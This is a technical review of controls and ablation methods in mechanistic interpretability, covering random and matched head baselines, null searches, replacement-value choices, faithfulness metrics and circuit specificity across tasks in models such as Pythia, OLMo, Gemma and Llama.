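A single random set can be atypical. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, identified induction heads in several models by their attention patterns, removed them as a group, and compared the effect with that of removing one random set of heads from the same layers. In one comparison, on sequences of random tokens, removing the random heads raised the rate at which Pythia 1B predicted the copied token from 4.05% to 36.05%, so removing almost any other set would look harmful next to it.

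Xu then made eight more draws, which averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Three further experiments did not explain the first result. In OLMo 1B, another open model, the same check gave figures between 0.75% and 1.95% around a baseline of 1.00%, so a single draw would have been enough. A researcher can't tell whether one draw is enough without making more. Xu recommends at least five when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Five draws are enough to show that the results vary widely, but the smallest p-value they allow is 0.17.

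Layer matching is particularly weak in the first few layers, where removing almost any group of heads can do damage. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this on sequences such as days of the week, where the model must supply the next item. The selected heads were those that attended most strongly to the current token. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after removing five heads. OLMoE, a model related to OLMo, routes each token through a few of its many MLP blocks.

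| Model | Selected heads | One same-layer draw | Ten same-layer draws (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −3 | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −41 | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −43 | −21 ± 32 |

Ablating the selected heads in Pythia 1B appears to do 11 times as much damage as ablating random ones when the comparison uses a single random draw, but the ratio falls to 1.8 with ten draws. At least one of the ten random sets lowered accuracy by 73 points when ablated, far more than the selected set did. The Monte Carlo p-value is therefore at least 2/11, or 0.18, so there is no good evidence here that the selected heads matter more than random ones.

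In OLMo 1B, all five selected heads are in layer 0. Xu attributes the large control effects to layer 0's processing of the input, which every later layer needs. That fits OLMo, but the heads selected in Pythia 1B are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, so the problem extends beyond layer 0. OLMo's result also has a floor effect, because removing the selected heads lowered accuracy from 80.5% to zero and the measure could not have shown a bigger difference from the controls.

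Early heads can sometimes be tested. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu also trained a small model to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads in layer 0 lowered its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 85%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 13%, but more than doubled the model's loss on ordinary text, which removing only the first four had barely changed. The control worked here because the rest of the layer did little for retrieval.

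A control set can also contain parts of the mechanism that the search missed. In OLMoE, removing four induction heads lowered copying accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in those layers with induction-like behaviour. Excluding the selected heads from the random draws doesn't prevent this. When removing the control heads does a lot of damage, the selected heads may matter no more than others, or the circuit may be incomplete.

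Reporting the control results themselves is safer than dividing the selected set's effect by their average. Xu reports that removing one set of heads in OLMoE did 34 times as much damage on the indirect-object task as removing random heads. Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, while removing a random set lowered it by an average of 0.5 points across ten sets, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The standard error of that average is about 1.6 points. If the true average drop is 3.7 points, two standard errors larger, the ratio is only about 5. The difference, roughly 18 points as measured, is large either way.

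### Matching on observable behaviour

Heads in the same layer can differ greatly in how active they are, so a stricter control matches the random heads to the selected ones on properties a researcher can measure without ablation.

*Copying Before Suppression* uses this control to study a temporary fault in the Pythia models. Early in training, the models score the repeated name above the correct one on the indirect-object task. The paper traces part of this fault to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing each head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name shifts the scores towards the correct name.

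Any heads that attend to names and write strongly to the output might have the same effect, so the paper built 200 control sets of heads from the same layers with similar values on six properties:

- attention from the last position to the first mention of the repeated name
- attention to its second mention
- attention to the other name
- the size of the head's output
- how far that output directly raises the repeated name's logit
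- how strongly the information the head reads at the first mention depends on which name is there.

The random draws excluded the selected heads, and the paper measured every set on the same held-out prompts, in both the official Pythia 160M and a separately trained copy with the same architecture. The table's first measure is the usual logit difference. The second, stricter measure compares the right name with either the repeated name or a third name that isn't in the prompt, whichever is higher.

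| Model and measure | Selected heads | Range of 200 control sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, logit difference | 1.092 | −0.023 to 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Official, three names | 0.410 | −0.023 to 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Retrained, logit difference | 0.319 | −0.007 to 0.316 | 0.005 |
| Retrained, three names | 0.240 | −0.016 to 0.250 | 0.015 |

The first and third rows have the same p-value because it depends only on how many control sets did at least as well as the selected heads, and none did in either case. The margins are very different, however. In the official model, the selected heads have about 20 times the effect of the best control set, while in the retrained model they beat the best control set by 0.003. On the stricter measure, two of the 200 control sets matched or beat the selected heads in the retrained model (p = 0.015). The evidence for a distinct group of copying heads is therefore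 strong in the official model but weak in the retrained one. Readers can see this difference only because the paper gives the full ranges.

Each matched head must come from the same layer as the selected one, which limits how similar it can be. In layer 4 of the official model, the search selected four of the 12 heads, leaving eight to match them with. If the selected heads were the most extreme in their layer, even the closest of the eight could be quite different. Matching too closely can also hide the mechanism that the control was meant to test. Raising the repeated name's logit is part of what a copying head does, so a very close match on that property might be another copying head.

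Li and colleagues match heads by output size alone. For each selected head, they draw a replacement from the four heads in the same layer with the closest output sizes. They leave the selected heads in the pool, so each one can be drawn as its own replacement, and about a quarter of the heads in an average control set come from the set under test. This makes the control harder to beat, and a small difference between the two sets would be hard to interpret.

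### Repeating the whole search on relabelled data

A selection-matched null reruns the entire search on data with the effect removed. This shows how good a set the search finds when there is no effect to find. The baselines so far can't show this because they only compare the set already selected with other sets.

Li and colleagues used both approaches on Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when a prompt contained 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of 50 Bs and 150 Cs. Their search had three stages:

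1. Rank all the heads by how much their direct contribution to the preference changes with the counts, and keep the top 192.
2. Ablate and patch each of these heads separately, and keep the best 48.
3. Build up a set of at most 12 heads, each time adding the head that most improves the whole set's score.

They first compared the resulting sets with random heads from the same layers, using 120 draws per run. Ablating the random heads removed 2% to 7% of the model's response to the counts on average, while ablating the selected heads removed 66% to 92%.

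They also tested heads from the letter prompts on a different task. The model read 16 reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, then answered yes or no to whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads selected only on letter prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for layer-matched random sets and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. The search that chose the first set used no reports, so the set's larger effect than random heads can't come from fitting the reports' wording. Both tasks used yes and no as answers, though, so the shared heads might help produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

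For the selection-matched null, Li and colleagues took each pair of prompts, one with many Bs and one with few, and swapped their labels with probability one half. This left the prompts unchanged but removed any consistent relation between the labels and the counts. They reran all three stages on the relabelled data 99 times, each time scoring the winning set on relabelled evaluation prompts. The score combines how much of the response a set removes with how well patching the set reproduces the response. The real search scored 2.69 logits, higher than any of the reruns, so p = 1/100.

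That result is still uncertain because there were so few reruns. If none of 99 relabelled searches matches the real one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such matches runs from 0 to 3.7%. The test was also possible for only the random letter order, because the procedure needs at least eight different pairs of prompts and the other three orders had only one each.

This kind of null is strict in principle, but it was easy to beat here. A set's score cannot exceed the difference in the model's preference between the two labelled groups, and relabelling nearly eliminates that difference. With 96 pairs and a real response of about 3 logits, the difference after relabelling would typically be about 0.3 logits. A search that explained only half of the real response would have scored about 1.5 and probably still beaten all 99 reruns. The test is good evidence that the model responds to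 the counts and that the search found heads involved in the response. The layer-matched draws are better evidence that the response runs mainly through those heads.

Attribution patching needs only three passes per prompt pair, so rerunning the search with relabelled prompts takes little compute. But the rerun is a valid null only if the search keeps the sign of each score. If a researcher takes the absolute value on every pair before averaging, swapping the clean and corrupted prompts changes a head's score very little. The rerun would then find much the same heads as the original search and wouldn't show what the search selects when there is nothing to find.

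### Repeating the search on random weights

The last baseline keeps the data but randomises the model's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents it as a general hypothesis test. The researcher chooses a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits, such as faithfulness for a circuit. They then run the full method on several randomised versions of the model and compare the real model's statistic with theirs. Nineteen random networks are enough to reach p = 0.05.

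Faithfulness can be misleading when comparing circuits from trained and untrained networks. An untrained network can't do the indirect-object task, but its outputs on the two prompts still differ slightly, and a search can find components that account for most of that difference. Because faithfulness is a ratio, it may be close to 1 even though the effect is a tiny fraction of a logit. Comparing the effects in logits would favor the trained model simply because it can do the task. It is more useful to compare how many components the search needs to reach a given faithfulness in each network. If the search needs just as few in an untrained network, a small circuit is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

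A circuit can pass this test without being specific to its task. Training produces general-purpose components, such as the first MLP block of GPT-2, which a random network lacks. A circuit made mostly of such components could easily beat the random networks.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports results from a related search for individual features in a model's activations, rather than for circuits. The paper ran the same search on untrained versions of three models. Guessing would score 0.5, and a feature must score at least 0.75 to count as found.

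| Model | Score when trained | Score with random weights | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random networks scored above 0.5 in all three cases. The paper attributes this to similarities between the tokens' input vectors, some of which remain after the vectors pass through random layers. Chance level would therefore have been too low a baseline for the trained models. The paper used only one set of random weights per model, so it's unclear whether the 11 features in Mistral are typical of untrained networks or a result of those particular weights.

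## What an ablation test can and cannot show

Controls of this kind correct for how a researcher chose the components, but they don't change what an ablation measures. That depends on what replaces the missing output, whether the researcher removes whole components or single connections, and how the score combines results from different prompts. So even a drop in the score that remains after every control supports only some claims about a circuit.

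### Three replacements and three counterfactuals

Suppose a head's output is a single number, which is 5 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on average over the task. A researcher can ablate the head on the clean prompt by replacing the 5 with 0, 3 or 1.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average, which here are 3 and +2. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes the deviation. Resample ablation also keeps the average, but replaces the deviation with one from another prompt, here −2. The counterfactuals are therefore different:

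- Zero ablation estimates how the model would behave if the head contributed nothing, not even what it contributes on every prompt.
- Mean ablation estimates how it would behave if the head's output never varied.
- Resample ablation estimates how it would behave if this head alone had processed a different prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one dose scale, where +1 is the clean value, −1 is the value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. In the example, replacing the 5 with 3 gives a dose of 0, and replacing it with 1 gives −1. Replacing it with zero gives −1.5, which is past the value for the opposite answer. For a head whose two values were 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint, so the same operation can be much stronger for one head than for another. Ahmad and colleagues also argue that apparent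 self-repair is often a steady opposing contribution that shrinks when the signal it opposes shrinks.

Mean and resample ablation can disagree too. As McGrath and colleagues point out, mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects of different replacements. Suppose a head outputs 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, and the output measure is the square of that number. The measure is 1 on every prompt and stays at 1 under resampling, so the head appears irrelevant. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 0, a value it never takes on a real prompt. This lowers the measure to 0, so the head appears essential.

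Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using. Spoofing is damage caused by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Zero ablation and mean ablation may insert values that the component never takes. Resampling inserts a value that the component takes on another prompt, but this value can conflict with the rest of the run, for example if one head carries "John" from the other prompt while the others still carry "Mary".

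Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give a clear case of spoofing in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They had Pythia 2.8B name which of three sports an athlete plays, and tested two ablations that each removed all information about the athlete. Replacing every activation with its mean reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Replacing the activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in another sport reduced accuracy to 0%, because the model then named the other sport.

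To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. They call this optimal ablation. They compared the damage from optimal ablation with the damage from the usual methods for each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
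|---|---|
| Zero | 11% |
| Value from a random prompt of the same task | 18% |
| Mean over the task | 33% |
| Value from a matched prompt with different names | 89% |

For the typical component, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from zero, mean and random resampling ablation to spoofing, since the best constant contains no information about the prompt either. Using activations from a matched prompt brings the damage much closer to that of the best constant, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activations conflict less with the rest of the run. But if every prompt in the task calls for a name, the best constant can help the model produce one, and the test will then miss the component's usual contribution to doing so.

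### When the choice changes the conclusion

A 2026 experiment, run by one person on a home computer, shows how much an ablation result can depend on what replaces a head's output. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, found a feature that becomes active when a word or phrase repeats, and ablated that layer's heads one at a time to see which of them drove it. Under zero ablation it appeared to be head 3, whose removal cut the feature's activation by 57%. No head appeared to drive the feature under mean ablation, where removing head 3 raised the activation by 7% and the largest change was a 14% rise from removing head 2.

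The experimenter had drafted a description of a one-head circuit before trying the second method, mean ablation. But mean ablation doesn't rule out head 3, because the averages came from the same kind of repetitive text as the test. If head 3 supports the feature in much the same way throughout that text, the average still contains that support. The experiment covered one layer of one model and didn't include resampling. A second feature fell by about 30% under both methods when the experimenter removed head 6, so the methods sometimes agree.

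Zero and mean ablation also agree when researchers remove large circuits. Li and Subramani measured the drop in accuracy on each of six tasks after removing that task's circuit. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Removing a large circuit may do so much damage that the choice of replacement value hardly matters.

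Small effects depend more on the choice of ablation. Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from than on other bands. This advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p between 0.09 and 0.21), and it disappeared under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence about the larger models, because zeroing most of their edges reduced accuracy to below 0.4%, too low for any advantage to show. The mean-ablation result is a better reason to doubt that the circuits were specialised.

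### Why faithfulness scores move

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with mean values, counting each head as part of the circuit only at specific token positions.

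| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use values from individual prompts instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
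| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Much higher |

The difference between heads and connections matters because Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections. Keeping a head intact keeps all its connections to other heads in the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. Their published score therefore describes a larger circuit than the one they proposed. Ablating connections at the specified positions most closely matches their hypothesis. It gives a score well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

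No standard correction would make these scores comparable. In a circuit that completes Python documentation, taking account of token positions lowered the score instead of raising it.

The averaging rule alone can change the score a lot. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while the individual scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

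Components that oppose the right answer, and so make scores above 100% possible, can have large effects. In the models studied in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), about two dozen heads oppose the most recently seen label, and removing them nearly triples the preference for the right label. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the selected circuits and replaced everything else. The share of predictions that survived differed by thirty points depending on the replacement, and zero gave the most favourable results. The paper's explanation is that most contributions to the residual stream count against the token the model finally predicts, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those opposing contributions.

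A high score can therefore be as much of a warning as a low one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, so its logit difference was more than three times the full model's, and 0.07 for another circuit in Gemma. Adding features moved the scores towards 1 slowly and unevenly.

If the circuit is a set of components, we can test it by restoring its clean activations in a corrupted run (denoising) or by corrupting everything else. Denoising is the easier test to pass, because the clean signal can spread from the components through connections outside the circuit.

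Miller and colleagues conclude that the research question should determine the type of ablation. They recommend zero ablation if the indirect-object circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. The reference set used to compute the mean also matters. Replacing activations with their average over ordinary web text would also remove most of the tendency to output a name, because most web text doesn't call for one.

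Miller and colleagues show that a circuit can depend on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program so that its mechanism is known. The model's task is to give the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this connection breaks the model, but resampling it changes nothing, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when they tested three search methods based on resampling, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, all three recovered it perfectly.

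### Turning the circuit claim into hypothesis tests

There is no obvious threshold for deciding whether a faithfulness of 87% is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the single score with five tests. Three test strict ideals: the circuit should do as well as the model, nothing outside it should matter for the task, and it should contain no useless connections. The other two compare the circuit with random ones.

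| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | The full model on the same prompts |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its original scores | HSIC, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations | The same scores, shuffled between prompts |
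| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing over 90% of irrelevant ones | Share of irrelevant connections that matter less | Connections on random paths added to the circuit |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of 100 random circuits that are less faithful | Random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of 100 random circuits whose removal does less damage | Random circuits from outside the circuit, or from the whole model |

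A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, but it passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if the data reject it.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled models and four circuits from trained transformers. Two of the trained circuits, for indirect objects and for completing a date with a later year, are in GPT-2 small. The other two, for induction and Python documentation, are in much smaller models. The compiled circuits passed all three strict tests, but none of the trained circuits passed the equivalence test. The indirect-object circuit came closest, outscoring the model on 24% of prompts, compared with 3% to 10% for the others.

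Only the induction circuit passed the independence test. This is weak support, because a test can fail to reject a null hypothesis when it has too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The induction data had only 40 sequences. The indirect-object and documentation circuits failed the test, even though their measured dependence was the same as the induction circuit's to three decimal places (0.001).

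The induction circuit also passed minimality. The paper's main results list the documentation circuit as passing too, but its appendix says that only the induction and compiled circuits passed. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the documentation circuit's connections stood out from irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the date circuit's connections and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

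All four circuits did better against random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the two smaller circuits were more faithful than random ones with 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

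Under resample ablation, removing the indirect-object or date circuit did more damage than replacing the activations of the entire model. This did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Their circuits are also harder to compare with each other because they used zero ablation for induction and resampling for the other three trained circuits.

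Later work has kept the criteria but questioned whether they are enough. Li and Subramani cite Shi and colleagues for necessity and sufficiency, and argue that a circuit should also recur across examples and be specific to its task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates several meanings of "minimal". The weakest requires that at least one component is indispensable, a stronger one requires that every component is, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit works. Testing connections one at a time, as Shi and colleagues do, cannot establish the strongest.

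An ablation test can also mislead when parts are redundant, including in searches for backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking placed a backup head above another head only 60% to 75% of the time, depending on what replaced the removed head, compared with 50% by chance.

### Damage, readable information, repair and transfer

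Suppose a circuit passes these tests, and a researcher wants to say what one of its heads does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* separates four kinds of evidence for such a claim:

1. Removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. After an ablation, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
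4. Moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation there.

The study tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five types of task, including time arithmetic ("What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?"). In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 nats on any other type. A classifier could identify the task type from the outputs of Qwen's selected heads with 77% to 91% accuracy across task types.

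The leading head for time arithmetic was head 0 in layer 0. Restoring its output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% for restoring it while the model produced the answer. So the head matters mainly for processing the question, but these results don't show that it passes later layers information about whether to add or subtract.

If the component's output carries information about whether to add or subtract, moving it from an addition question into a subtraction question should push the model towards adding. With "3 hours after 2:00" as the source and "3 hours before 2:00" as the target, the model should become more likely to answer 5:00. The study found an average increase of 1.209 nats for the source's answer, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as probable.

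The matched control used two questions that asked for the same operation in different words. A patch between them can't switch the operation, so any rise in the source question's answer must have another cause. That answer rose by 1.338 nats, more than in the real test, and answers of the wrong format rose as well. The head's output carried the general context of the source question into the target, with no sign of a separate instruction to add. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, which can only combine information from the tokens' original vectors.

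Other heads failed the transfer test more clearly. In Llama 3 8B, restoring one head's output repaired all the damage on questions about the properties of numbers, but moving that output to another question changed the log-probability of the source question's answer by only 0.001. The study highlights eight heads or sets of heads for their role in reading the prompt, and all eight failed the test.

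These failures don't show that the models lack a transferable instruction. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it may not be sensitive enough. In a check on Qwen, inserting a direction known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, overriding the operation worked in one of three training runs. The other two runs had no compact signal to move.

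Transfer is also a demanding standard. A head may help select the operation without having enough effect to override all the other heads that use the word "before". A failed transfer is therefore evidence against the claim that one head stores the operation, but not against the claim that the head is part of the circuit.

A successful patch can also mislead, because it may change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains this using an analysis by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects the answer, but is 0 on every ordinary prompt. If a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers change together, copying the value from an addition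 prompt into a subtraction prompt turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is no longer 0. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and does not change the answer.

### Matching the intervention to the claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that changing the output by patching a set of components shows that the set is one way to control the behaviour, but not that the model needs it or that no other set would work. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability. One assumption behind ablation is that the replacement value does no damage of its own.

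| Claim | Intervention it requires | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the component's whole output, including its constant part | Zero ablation, or mean ablation over ordinary text | Matched random components, and a second replacement value to check for spoofing |
| The model needs what the component carries about this prompt | Resample ablation from a prompt that differs only in that information | Matched random components |
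| The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour | Ablate everything outside it, at the level of components, connections and positions that the claim specifies | Random circuits of several sizes, with scores for individual prompts |
| The circuit has no useless parts | Remove its parts singly and in groups | Irrelevant parts added to the circuit |
| Nothing outside the circuit matters for the task | Remove the whole circuit | Performance with no remaining relation to the original model's, on enough data to detect one |
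| The component's output contains readable information | None, since a classifier is enough | New prompts that share the same words or answers but differ in the information |
| The component does its work while the model reads the prompt | Ablate it everywhere, then restore it at the prompt's positions | Restoring it at the answer's positions |
| The component stores an operation that works in other prompts | Move its output into a prompt that asks for a different operation | Sources with the same operation, sources with the same answer, and random changes of equal size |

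## Does the circuit belong to its task?

Most of these tests use prompts from a single task, so they can't distinguish components the model needs for that task from components it needs for everything. For example, Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small beat every random set on copying but failed a test of whether they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

Comparing a circuit with random sets of components doesn't show whether the circuit is specific to its task, because most components in a random set matter little for any task. The researcher has to compare tasks instead.

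### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani do this by exchanging circuits between tasks. Let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A when the researcher removes the circuit found for task B. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all the other tasks B.

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points. If removing the circuits for two other tasks, one at a time, lowers it by 5 and 15 points, the average is 10, so the gap is 50 points and the addition circuit is specific. If the drops are instead 55 and 61 points, the average is 58, so the gap is 2 points and all three circuits matter about equally for addition.

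The other tasks' circuits are a demanding control because they come from the same search, with the same biases towards certain layers and types of component. But the gap can be small even when circuits are specific to their tasks. If every removal takes accuracy to zero, the gap is zero whatever the circuits contain. Including a closely related task also reduces the gap, because removing a good circuit for one task should damage performance on the other.

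### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured the gap on two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. For each task and model, the procedure had four steps:

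1. Score every component on each of 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG or RelP, and keep the top 10% for that prompt.
2. Form a consensus circuit from the components that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.
3. Set the outputs of the circuit to zero, and measure accuracy on 200 other prompts.
4. Do the same with a capacity-conserved control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type.

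The control is needed because removing any part of a network reduces what it can do. Li and Subramani define necessity as the accuracy with the control removed minus the accuracy with the circuit removed, divided by the model's normal accuracy. They also measure reuse, the average share of each prompt's top 10% of components that belongs to the consensus circuit. They ran the procedure on heads and MLP blocks, then on individual MLP neurons.

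| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

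The circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The RelP average of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7). The other three models range from −1.0 to 1.1.

Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that score highly on a typical prompt. They also become less specific as they get larger. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gap fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

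### Why the circuits overlap

Under EAP-IG, the head-and-block circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of a tenth of the model's components. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC sets, which overlapped by between 0.35 and 0.56.

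Some of this overlap is unavoidable when a score favours MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Its EAP-IG circuit for addition has about 24 components, all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

The same shortage of blocks weakens the capacity-conserved control. The circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks, which leaves too few for a control that matches it by type. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% for every addition prompt includes all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for the control. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore come partly from comparing large blocks with small heads.

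The specificity gap doesn't use this control, but it has a different weakness here. A model without most of its MLP blocks probably can't do any of the tasks, so the gap would be close to zero even if a few components in each circuit were specific. Smaller circuits are a better test. When Li and Subramani kept the top 5% of components, most gaps were still near zero. At 1%, which is three components per prompt in Gemma 2 2B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

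Addition also stood out when they separated the shared and exclusive parts of each pair of circuits, using only components that ranked in the top 10% on all 1,000 prompts. For the other five tasks, removing the shared part hurt performance most, and removing the exclusive part generally hurt other tasks at least as much as its own. For addition, removing the exclusive part reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition is the only one of the six tasks whose answer isn't one of a few options, which may be why more of its circuit is specific to it.

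In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of all the blocks in the model, and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads attend from the last position of the prompt:

- A head in layer 4 sends 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a head an attention sink.
- A head in layer 15 sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. On addition, 34% of its attention goes to the digits, and on indirect objects 47% goes to the names.
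- A head in layer 9 divides its attention between the opening marker and the body of the prompt.

The head in layer 15 seems to attend to whatever the task is about, which would be useful for almost any task. But attention patterns don't show how a head uses the tokens it attends to, and Li and Subramani didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

### Circuits that leave out the answer

The specificity of neuron circuits has a clear exception. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged.

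A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani repeated the search with about 16,000 sparse features per layer. The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit, but were otherwise similar. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks.

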